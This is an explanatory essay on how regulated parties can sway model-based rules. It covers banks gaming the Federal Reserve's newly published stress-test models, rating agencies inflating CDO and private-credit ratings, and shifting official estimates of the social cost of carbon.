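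Secret models would not fully prevent this, because banks can learn from the results of past tests. Leitner and Williams point out that even partial disclosure, such as the loss rates for hypothetical portfolios that the Fed began publishing in 2019, could push banks towards similar holdings.

The Federal Reserve accepts that publication could help banks arrange their holdings to minimize required capital, and that risks could build up where its models are weak. It also expects banks to rely less on their own risk models. Those models differ, so when one bank underestimates a danger, another may not. The Fed still concluded that the benefits justify publication.

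### What banks do around a test

The evidence on how banks respond to stress tests is weaker than the German evidence on internal models, because every large American bank faces the same test. Researchers have to compare large banks with smaller ones or follow the large banks over time.

Banks might improve their balance sheets just for the test date. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett and colleagues, 2020) compared tested banks with untested ones. The tested banks' capital ratios rose more in the quarter the test uses as its starting point, and the increase reversed afterwards. Window dressing would produce this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive because tested banks are much larger and differ from the others in many ways.

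There is also some evidence of crowding. Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, found that large banks' loan portfolios had become more alike since the tests began. Banks that did badly in a test tended to move towards the portfolios of banks that did well. This could be innocent, since a bank that gives up dangerous loans after a bad result is doing what the Fed wants. To distinguish gaming from a real reduction in risk, one would need to know whether the new loans later lost less than the old ones would have.

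Both studies come from the years when most of the model was secret. They suggest that banks respond to the test, but they can't show how much more banks would respond to published equations. The Fed did not estimate this before it decided to publish.

### The banks' lawsuit and Barr's dissent

In December 2024 the Fed announced it would disclose its models and take public comment on them. The same month, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued for more transparency and a say in how the Fed makes the rules, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The industry's case draws on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments. In a February 2026 letter to the Fed, SIFMA and other trade associations called transparency critical to meeting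 that law's requirements.

The two sides asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared its proposals. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the Fed said it intended to disclose the models and propose a yearly comment process by the end of September 2025. The Fed released the proposal on October 24. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed it but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). She said the test's longstanding problems included secrecy, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal.

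Secrecy makes it harder for a bank to game the test, but it also makes it harder for anyone to see whether the Fed has chosen its assumptions to get a particular result. The Fed argues that outsiders will trust the results more if they can check this. Publication also lets outsiders correct errors. The Fed's example is feedback on its revenue model in connection with Goldman Sachs's successful appeal in 2024.

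Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair and still a governor, cast the only vote against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into riskier assets wherever the Fed's published models put the risk below the banks' own estimates, and would put on temporary hedges that they could not realistically keep in a crisis. He complained that the Fed admitted in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He also noted that the Fed can't take back a model once it has published it.

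Barr also worried about pressure on the model itself. In a statement the Federal Reserve (2025) had published in April, he argued that banks would object to assumptions that raised their requirements and say nothing about assumptions that were too generous. If the Fed responded mainly to the comments it received, the test would become a "one-way ratchet" towards lower capital. Banks would then be gaming the test by influencing its assumptions. Academics and other critics can comment too, but a bank with billions of dollars at stake has far more reason to pay people to read the equations.

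Barr thought the weakening had begun before the Fed received any comments. When the Fed published the old models, it also proposed changes for 2026. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model relied on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gave banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

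Til Schuermann of the consultancy Oliver Wyman told GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that the capital relief in the 2026 test was neither significant nor surprising, given how conservative the models had been since the financial crisis. But he called one change to the market shock "a bit aggressive". The shock allows for the time a bank would need to sell or hedge its positions, and a shorter time generally means a smaller loss. The Fed had cut that time from twelve months to three for securitized products, which are bundles of loans sold to investors.

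### The rules of September 2026

Barr dissented again in February 2026, when the Fed left buffers unchanged until 2027. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) said the comment process was already making the test stagnate, since banks would keep buffers at "outdated levels" rather than get new ones reflecting their current risks. Banks also had time to adjust their balance sheets before the test, because the Fed had published its draft scenarios in October 2025 and the existing rules measured balance sheets on December 31. Another Fed official acknowledged this problem but said the freeze had reduced it, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

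In an April letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, both Democrats, urged the Fed to withdraw the proposals. The Fed still adopted rules on September 30 that are reportedly close to the 2025 proposals, and Barr was again the only opponent. From 2028, a bank that takes the test every year will have a buffer based on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

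Averaging does little to discourage gaming. A trick that improves one year's result by 0.2 percentage points now lowers the buffer by 0.1 points in each of two years, so the total benefit is the same.

The new calendar should help more. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed planned to measure balance sheets on September 30, before publishing the draft scenarios, so that banks could not rearrange their holdings to suit them. The data would be three months older as a result. For the market shock, the Fed would choose the measurement date from a whole year instead of a five-month window, and that year would also end before the scenarios came out. A bank that wanted its trading portfolio to look safer for the test would have to keep it that way all year. Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations also face two market shocks instead of one, and the Fed counts whichever causes the larger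 loss, so a hedge against one kind of crash is less likely to be enough.

These measures work against temporary changes timed to the test. They do much less against a bank that permanently moves into assets whose risk the models underestimate, because the bank can read the equations and does not need to know the test date. The scenarios have also become easier to predict. Under the proposed guidelines, for example, the dollar normally rises by 15 percent against the euro, but if it has already risen by 5 percent over the past year, the Fed would lower the figure to 10 percent. The Fed keeps some room for judgment, but a bank can work out much of the next scenario from public data.

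Barr has proposed removing the reward for gaming the test instead. In September 2025 he called for separating the stress test from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. As PwC describes the plan, regulation would set standard buffers, and the Fed could require more from particular banks where necessary. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the test to be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses, not a way to set capital. The Fed could then keep its models secret with less unfairness to banks, since a secret formula would no longer determine their capital requirements. But a standard buffer has the same weakness as the fixed risk weights of 1988, so the Fed would have to notice when a bank took more risk and be willing to act.

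If the Fed keeps the published test binding, outsiders can check Barr's prediction about riskier assets. With the equations public, they can calculate the loss the models project for each type of loan and compare it with what those loans later lose. If the tested banks have moved into the types whose losses the models underestimate most, and smaller banks outside the test have not, that would be much stronger evidence of gaming than anyone has now.

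## How did risky mortgage securities earn top credit ratings?

Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that designed mortgage securities could run the same models that rating agencies would use to score those securities. The agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay a debt, gave the banks the software for free. The banks also chose which agencies to hire, and the issuers of the securities paid the fees, so both the banks and the agencies gained from high grades. Grades run from AAA, the highest, through AA and A to BBB, the lowest investment grade, and then to BB and below. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches.

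### Why the grade mattered

A rating is one firm's opinion, but regulators made it binding by writing it into their rules. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) explain in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that capital requirements for banks, insurers and securities dealers depended on the ratings of their assets, and that pension funds faced limits on what they could buy. An investor whose rules excluded company loans rated B could still buy a AAA security backed by a pool of those loans. The security also paid more interest than a corporate bond with the same rating.

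Regulations don't fully explain why investors wanted AAA ratings in particular. Money market funds could hold securities in any of the three highest rating categories, and in mid-2008 American banks did not yet have to apply Basel II, which ties capital to ratings. Yet issuers typically sold 70 to 85 percent of a deal as AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors regarded only AAA securities as risk-free.

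### How slicing makes a safe security from risky loans

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) sells securities in layers called tranches and uses the money to buy a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities. Losses on the pool fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the top one only after wiping out every tranche below it.

Suppose a pool holds two loans of $1 million, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The lower tranche takes the first $1 million of losses, so the upper tranche loses money only if both loans default. The chance of that is 1 percent if the defaults are independent, but 10 percent if the two loans always default together, which makes the upper tranche as risky as either loan alone.

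An agency therefore has to estimate how strongly defaults move together (their correlation). Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the procedure in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The agency's software simulates the pool many times and finds a loss that the pool should exceed no more often than the agency's AAA standard allows. The part of the pool that would remain after that loss can be rated AAA.

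A formula by Vasicek approximates the simulation for a large pool. The share of loans that default in the severe scenario is Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q)) / √(1 − ρ)], where p is each loan's chance of default, ρ is the correlation, q is the probability the standard allows, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a CDO holds $1 billion of small loans, each with a 20 percent chance of default, and recovers 40 percent of what defaulting borrowers owe. If the standard allows a probability of 0.2 percent, the results are as follows.

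| Assumed correlation | Loss in the severe scenario | Largest AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $486 million | $514 million |
| 0.20 | $414 million | $586 million |
| 0.10 | $317 million | $683 million |
| 0.05 | $252 million | $748 million |

Lowering the assumed correlation from 0.20 to 0.10 creates another $97 million of AAA securities from the same loans. Outsiders had difficulty checking the assumption because a high correlation is visible mainly in a crisis. Griffin and Tang ran a similar simulation for a real pool of 210 corporate loans from October 2006, with an average correlation of 0.22, and found that it could support a AAA tranche of 53.5 percent.

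Because the banks had the software, they usually knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a tranche fell short, they could change its size or argue with the agency about the assumptions. Many deals only just met the standard.

### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) later identified the agency as S&P. On average, 63.4 percent of a deal qualified for AAA under the agency's model, but 75.5 percent carried that rating. Griffin and Tang call this difference of 12.1 percentage points the adjustment. It comes to $121 million on a $1 billion deal.

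The deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model received the largest adjustments. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed a AAA tranche of 42.6 percent, and the adjustment added 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. As a result, CDOs with very different pools had AAA tranches of similar size.

Agencies said they considered the manager's experience, insurance against losses and access to emergency cash in addition to their models' results. In Griffin and Tang's data, however, these factors explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. The agency also ran a separate analysis of each deal's cash flows, which might have justified a larger tranche. But among the 408 deals with data, those with a wider margin in that analysis received smaller adjustments.

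Deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of deal and the year of issue. Those deals should have held up better if the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the model missed. The model's direct output was more accurate than the ratings the agency issued.

The agency also used a looser AAA standard in its model than the one it published. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA securities met only its published standard for AA. That April, it began applying the published standard to new deals but kept judging older deals by the looser one. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. The looser standard enlarged AAA tranches by another 2.7 points. In the published version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) conclude that after correcting for both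 practices, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

Griffin and Tang can't rule out a legitimate factor missing from their data, but that factor would have to favour the deals with the weakest model results and also be associated with worse performance later.

### A second team with the same model

One way to check the agency's motives is to compare two of its teams. One team rated new deals and dealt with the banks that brought them. A separate surveillance team used the same model to monitor the deals afterwards and had less reason to please the banks. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using reports made no more than 180 days apart.

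The surveillance team estimated correlations that were 14.9 percent higher on average. It judged the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of deals and at least one notch better in only 9.9 percent. Its assumptions added 1.6 percentage points to the loss in the severe scenario, which had averaged 32.5 percent of the pool. The increase was small, but many deals had little margin. In 19.7 percent of deals, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the agency's main test under the surveillance team's assumptions. The agency had not downgraded these tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

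CDOs often finish buying their loans after they are rated, but changes in the pools between the two reports don't fully explain the gap between the teams. The gap also appeared in pools that were nearly complete and in deals from before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Downgrades tended to be worse where the surveillance team had assumed a higher correlation, so its assumptions were better. Griffin and Tang report a common perception that the rating team had more staff and higher pay, though the surveillance team may still have had better analysts.

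### Shopping and catering

Issuers can get inflated ratings even from honest agencies, because agencies' estimates differ and an issuer can hire the most optimistic agency. Economists call this rating shopping. In rating catering, the agency takes part in the gaming by lowering its standards to win or keep business.

The distinction between shopping and catering affects the remedy. If the problem is shopping alone, issuers could disclose every agency they approached, and investors could infer that the missing ratings were probably worse. Disclosure helps much less with catering, because the stricter agency has already raised its rating to match the more lenient agency's.

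Benmelech and Dlugosz found evidence of rating shopping. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the issuer had failed to get a second good rating. Those rated by S&P alone did worse than those rated by Moody's or Fitch alone. But more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping of this kind can't explain most of the collapse. In commercial mortgage securities, the cushion below AAA tranches shrank significantly between 2001 and 2007, and Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, explores whether shopping was the reason.

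Griffin and colleagues reached a different result with 2,790 CDOs. Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7 percent of the AAA securities by value, and they almost always agreed. Investors trusted a second opinion and accepted a slightly lower interest rate for it, which was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, three times a typical rating fee. That trust was mistaken, because the odds of a formal event of default, such as a missed payment or a failed financial test, were about a third as high for deals with one of the two ratings as for deals with both. Only 11 percent of deals had just one of the two, so this comparison rests on a small and perhaps unusual group.

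Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the mortgage and other securities inside the pools of 534 CDOs, with ratings up to January 2008. Griffin and colleagues examined the CDOs' own tranches and followed them until June 2010, after many more downgrades. Ratings shopping may therefore have been common for the securities inside CDOs even if it was not the main problem for the CDOs' own tranches.

The stronger evidence for catering comes from 716 deals for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' assumed default probabilities differed by an average of 30.3 percent and their assumed correlations by 57.2 percent, but their published ratings matched. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by 7 percent. When S&P's assumptions about the pool were 10 percent more generous, Moody's adjusted upward by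 3.5 percent. After the crisis began, the agency that had seen more risk in a deal tended to downgrade it further than its rival.

Rating agencies did not share their workings with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what another was prepared to offer. Eric Kolchinsky, a former head of a CDO rating team at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he "was able to say no to just one particularly questionable deal". The banker on that deal took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, testified that underwriters used the threat of dropping an agency to get their way on disputed points.

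The pressure could also be friendlier. In an earlier draft of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) describe a former bank analyst whose job included persuading the agencies' analysts to accept a proposed deal. One agency analyst thanked her for teaching him so much. When she couldn't persuade an analyst, her boss called the analyst's boss.

Not every inquiry found misconduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang note that the only incriminating evidence was a few embarrassing messages. In the most famous, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed more than half of the risk in a deal, and added, "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the agency had compromised its standards to please issuers. The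 statistical studies are more persuasive than the emails because they cover hundreds of deals and compare the agency's conduct with its own rules.

### How much was honest error?

The agencies accept that the correlations they assumed were too low but say they came from historical data. Benmelech and Dlugosz also give this explanation considerable weight. On average, 70 percent of the assets in the CDOs they studied were securities backed by home loans, and about three quarters came from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. A nationwide fall in house prices would hurt all of these at once. Because CDOs had such similar structures, a model that failed to account for this risk would produce the same error in hundreds of deals.

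Griffin and Tang's figures by type of CDO support that view. The average adjustment was 8.1 points for CDOs that held mostly mortgage-related securities and 16.0 points for those that held corporate loans. Yet by mid-2009, 78.6 percent of the AAA tranches in the first group had been downgraded, compared with 30 percent in the second. Adjustments therefore can't explain why the mortgage deals did so much worse. Faulty assumptions about housing are a better explanation, but bias may have contributed to them. Griffin and Tang found the gap between the two teams' correlations most often in CDOs of mortgage-related securities, and they concluded that the rating team's more favourable assumptions were consistent with a conflict of interest.

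The most plausible explanation is that the models were badly wrong about housing and commercial pressure then inflated the ratings further. Honest error alone doesn't explain why S&P rated more debt AAA than its own model allowed, or why its adjustments depended on Moody's assumptions. A bank with access to a rating model can also exploit the model's unintentional errors, as it can with a published stress test.

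### What the reforms changed

Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an issuer could pay a small fee to break its contract with a rating agency and hide an unwelcome rating. The act called for issuers to disclose the ratings they had sought, and the European Union adopted rules to encourage competition among agencies. Griffin and colleagues warn that competition could make catering worse. They propose that agencies instead publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from their models. By 2013, some observers doubted that the SEC would change much.

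The two reforms with clearer results concern American insurers. After the crisis, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, stopped tying capital requirements for mortgage securities to credit ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that insurers, especially those short of capital, then kept more of their downgraded mortgage securities.

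The second reform, in 2021, made the capital charges for bonds more precise. Previously, every bond rated from AAA to A− had the same basic charge, 0.39 percent of its value, so insurers had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in that range. The new rules replaced six categories with twenty. On a $100 million bond, the charge fell from $390,000 to $160,000 for a AAA rating and rose to $1.02 million for an A− rating. A more precise rule reduces the incentive to buy the riskiest bonds in a category, but it also increases what an insurer gains from each notch if it can find a generous rating agency.

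### Private ratings for insurers

Many insurers turned to privately rated bonds. A private rating goes only to the issuer and a limited group of investors, usually under a confidentiality agreement, but it can determine an insurer's capital charge just as a public rating does. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the share of life insurers' bonds with private ratings rose from about 5 percent at the end of 2020 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2024. The insurers whose charges rose most under the reform increased their holdings of these bonds the most. As with German banks and their internal models, the response was strongest among firms with little capital to spare.

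To see whether private ratings were inflated, Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter. Privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. Among bonds with the same grade, the privately rated ones paid almost one percentage point more interest, which suggests investors knew they were riskier. After they corrected for the inflation, about half of the reform's apparent reduction in risk disappeared.

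A study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, posted in June 2026, compares ratings with actual losses. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, equivalent to two or three notches of rating inflation. A private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB+ or BB, a rating that would more than double the capital charge. Loss rates were below 1 percent, but the study covered fairly good years.

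The way business has shifted among raters is consistent with shopping or catering. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited in Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller specialist firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000. In the Columbia data, when a bond moved from the regulators' own rating staff to a private agency, its rating was more than four times as likely to rise as to fall.

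Two of the main private raters reject these conclusions. Morningstar DBRS said the Columbia paper contained "egregious errors" and pointed out that it treats all agencies alike even though they differ. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) calls the affair "much ado about nothing". The sums do look modest so far, since correcting the ratings would require about $4.5 billion more capital, or less than 1 percent of the $481 billion of privately rated assets that life insurers hold. But capital requirements are supposed to cover bad years, and private ratings have not yet been through a severe recession at close to this scale.

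Regulators have had trouble acting on their own evidence. The NAIC reviewed 109 securities that its staff had rated first and a private agency had rated later, and found that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. It withdrew its report of the review in 2025 after the industry objected, and had not published a new version as of June 2026.

In 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable, with a planned start in January 2026. KBRA (2026) describes the start as delayed, while *Insurers’ Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators’ Scrutiny*, by the policy consultancy Capstone, says the power took effect on schedule but the systems for using it were unfinished. Capstone expects the staff to use it rarely. They can challenge a rating only if it differs from their own by at least three notches, so much of the inflation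 that the Columbia study found would be too small to challenge.

The NAIC is also considering a process that could bar agencies with persistent problems. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that overly conservative rules could restrict useful investments without making insurers any safer. In October 2026 life insurers were opposing a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026).

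Meanwhile, the fastest-growing new structure is the rated note feeder, which invests in a private credit fund and sells rated notes to insurers. Moody's warns that these feeders save insurers capital but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). The NAIC says insurers will have to disclose more about their private investments in their year-end 2026 reports.

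## Who moves the numbers in climate-economy models?

The models that put a price on climate damage run to the year 2300, so nobody who uses the price today will learn whether it was right, whereas losses eventually expose an inflated bond rating. In the United States, the government that wants to adopt or repeal a climate rule also chooses the assumptions behind the price.

### From a ton of emissions to a dollar figure

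The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year, including lost harvests, illness and flood damage. The estimates come from integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine the economy and the climate in one set of equations. The US government's first full estimate, in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), used three of them, called DICE, PAGE and FUND.

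An integrated assessment model (IAM) starts from projections of population and economic output, which determine emissions. Further equations calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and how far it warms the planet. A damage function then converts the warming into lost output. To price a ton of carbon dioxide, the modeller runs the model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions in one year, and calculates the difference in damage for every later year. Discounting then converts those future losses into a present value.

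To discount a loss 100 years away at 3 percent, the modeller divides it by 1.03 a hundred times, so $100 of damage is worth $5.20 today. The same damage is worth $13.80 at 2 percent, $0.76 at 5 percent, and about $0.12 at 7 percent.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as δ + ηg. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, δ is how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, chose values to match market data. He set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent when growth is 2 percent. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, cited ethical arguments for counting future people's welfare equally. He set δ near zero and η at 1, which gives about 2 percent with the same growth.

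Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at around $20 or less, and Stern at more than $200. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, attributes the gap to differences in their inputs, including those for warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions. With Nordhaus's inputs, Stern would also have found a low social cost of carbon.

Under a 1993 executive order, federal agencies may adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. An agency multiplies the emissions a rule would prevent each year by that year's social cost of carbon, discounts the results and counts the total as a benefit. A rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions at a cost of $400 million would have a net benefit of $100 million if the social cost of carbon were $50 a ton, but a net loss of $330 million if it were $7 a ton.

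The social cost of carbon doesn't bind an agency the way a capital requirement binds a bank. Metcalf and Stock (2017) wrote in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that they knew of no major regulation it had decided. But agencies have lost in court for leaving it out. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the highway safety agency had put no value on lower emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2014 a judge in Colorado threw out a lease for a coal mine's expansion on similar grounds.

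### The official figure from 2010 to 2026

Before 2009, agencies chose their own values for the social cost of carbon. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, lists values from $0 to $159 a ton. After losing in court, the highway safety agency proposed $7, the average of a $14 worldwide estimate and a US-only estimate of zero. A few months later it recommended $33 for worldwide damage, based on a survey of published studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used the same survey that year and got $40 or $68, because it left out the older studies and sorted the rest by discount rate.

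The Obama administration set up the interagency group in 2009 so that agencies would use consistent values. The table shows the official value for a ton emitted in 2020, in roughly 2018 to 2020 dollars. The first entry is the group's value of $26 in 2007 dollars, adjusted for inflation.

| Published | Administration | Value per ton | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | $31 | Three IAMs, worldwide damage, 3 percent discount rate |
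| 2016 | Obama | $50 | The same, with newer versions of the three IAMs |
| 2017–2019 | Trump | $7 at 3 percent | US damage only, discount rates of 3 and 7 percent |
| 2021 | Biden | $51 | A return to the 2016 estimate |
| 2023 | Biden | $190 | 2 percent near-term discount rate, new damage functions and emissions projections |
| 2025 | Trump | None | Agencies should stop pricing emissions unless a law requires it |

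The increase between 2010 and 2016 came from changes made by the academics who maintain the three models. They had revised the damage functions, and two of the models now accounted for rising seas explicitly. The group itself kept the same discount rates and still weighted the models equally.

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group by executive order. EPA then ran the same three models but changed the discount rate and counted only damage within the United States. GAO's comparison shows that counting only domestic damage cut the figure from $50 to $7 at the same 3 percent discount rate. Using a 7 percent rate cut it further, to as little as $1, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a critic of the change. The administration used its lower estimates in rules that replaced Obama's limits on power plants and loosened his standards for cars, as S&P Global (2020) reported.

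Both changes had a basis in official guidance. In a 2003 circular, the White House budget office told agencies to focus on effects within the United States and to use rates of 3 and 7 percent. But the same circular was in force in 2010, when the interagency group chose to count worldwide damage. The group's reasons were that each country's emissions harm every country and that the United States can't solve the problem alone. Budget office staff told GAO that the circular gives agencies broad latitude to include effects abroad. So the guidance allowed the $7 figure but didn't require it.

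President Biden's officials restored the earlier estimate in 2021. EPA (2023) then introduced a new one with a rule on oil and gas pollution. In slides for Vermont officials, EPA (2024) presented the $190 figure as a response to the National Academies of Sciences' 2017 recommendations and quoted peer reviewers who called the work "a huge advance". GAO had found in 2020 that no federal agency was responsible for acting on those recommendations. The administration also changed the guidance that supported the figure when the White House budget office revised its circular in November 2023 to endorse a 2 percent discount rate, as the Institute for Policy Integrity notes.

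National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objected that EPA had not shown how much each new assumption contributed to the increase in its estimates. EPA's baseline had less than a third of the emissions in the earlier one, which would normally make an extra ton less harmful, yet its estimates of that harm were more than three times higher. The complaint about transparency is fair even if every change was an improvement. In 2017 EPA had kept the models and changed two assumptions, so it was easy to see why the estimates fell, but in 2023 it replaced most of the calculation at once.

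Trump's second administration abandoned the official figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memo of May 5, Clark (2025) told agencies that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate. He instructed them to put a dollar value on emissions only where a law plainly requires it, which he expected in "few to none" of their decisions. If an appeals court holds that a law does require it, agencies are to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow one court's ruling in other cases. The memo is executive guidance, so it doesn't overturn the 2008 decision, and a later president could withdraw it.

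In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding that its climate regulations for vehicles were based on, and the final rule appeared in the Federal Register on February 18. Trump said the repeal would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs, but in EPA's own analysis the costs of repealing the standards exceeded those savings, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. EPA went ahead despite the unfavourable score, which fits Metcalf and Stock's observation that such figures had not decided major rules.

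### Can a modeller get any answer?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks climate-economy models are "close to useless" for policy analysis. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he argues that modellers have so much freedom to choose the inputs that they can produce almost any result, and that the model then makes their opinions look like science.

Pindyck criticises the damage function most harshly. In DICE, T degrees of warming multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²). He says this formula came "out of thin air", because neither theory nor data can establish its shape at high temperatures. Someone who expects damage to accelerate could just as easily use T³ in place of T². Suppose π₁ is zero and the modeller sets π₂ so that 2 degrees of warming costs 2 percent of output. At 5 degrees, the loss is 11 percent with T² and 24 percent with T³. Records of small year-to-year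 changes in temperature can't show which is right.

Many modellers deal with uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the unknown inputs and running the model thousands of times. The interagency group combined three models, five scenarios for the economy and emissions, and 10,000 draws of the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, for a total of 150,000 runs at each discount rate. Pindyck argues that the probabilities are arbitrary too. He had compared three plausible distributions of future warming with the same average and spread, and they implied very different values for avoiding that warming. He would rely instead on expert opinion, perhaps with simple models that anyone can follow.

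Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock accept most of what Pindyck says about uncertainty, but they reject his remedy. They argue that an official figure should rest on the best available science, be open to review and reproduction by outsiders, survive in court, and be as free as possible from political influence. A panel of experts barred from using IAMs would fail most of these tests. It would exclude many of the people who know the subject best, and nobody could reproduce its answer. Governments also tend to balance such panels by political viewpoint. They think leaving the figure out would be even worse, because a missing benefit counts as zero in the sum.

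Metcalf and Stock have the stronger argument. Pindyck shows how far a modeller could move the figure, and the official values for the same ton, which range from $1 to $190, support him. But GAO could trace the 2017 fall to two assumptions only because EPA had used documented models. If a panel had lowered its estimate from $50 to $7, outsiders could have done little more than question the members' motives.

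Documentation did not prevent the change, however. Metcalf and Stock saw the White House's control of the process as a weakness, so they recommended updates on a fixed schedule and regular review by the National Academies. They also raised the possibility of moving the technical work to an independent agency. The Academies published their recommendations in January 2017, and the group was disbanded two months later. A lasting safeguard would probably need a law, because a president can undo any safeguard that rests on a presidential order.

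Clark's memo repeats part of Pindyck's case. Clark wrote that the uncertainties were too great to calculate a dollar value and that publishing one would mislead the public. But Pindyck thinks the main reason for a strict climate policy is the chance of a climate catastrophe, which IAMs can't estimate. He also notes that almost no economist doubts that burning carbon harms people other than those who burn it.

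### The central banks' scenarios

Central banks and bank supervisors use IAMs to explore how climate change could affect the financial system. Many take their scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan have all used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, according to *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, a review by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

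In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System published its fifth generation of long-term scenarios, with a new damage function (NGFS 2024). Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had developed the function in a study that *Nature* published that April. The function took account of swings in temperature and rainfall as well as average warming, and it allowed the damage from a climate shock to persist. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, put the scenarios' projected losses at 15 percent of GDP by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, about three times the network's earlier estimates, but still thought the scenarios greatly understated the danger.

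*Nature* published two critiques of the study in August 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). The study had projected that climate change would lower world output by 62 percent by 2100, about three times the loss projected in similar earlier work. One group of critics traced the high estimate to anomalies in Uzbekistan's economic data. When they removed that country, the estimate was consistent with earlier studies.

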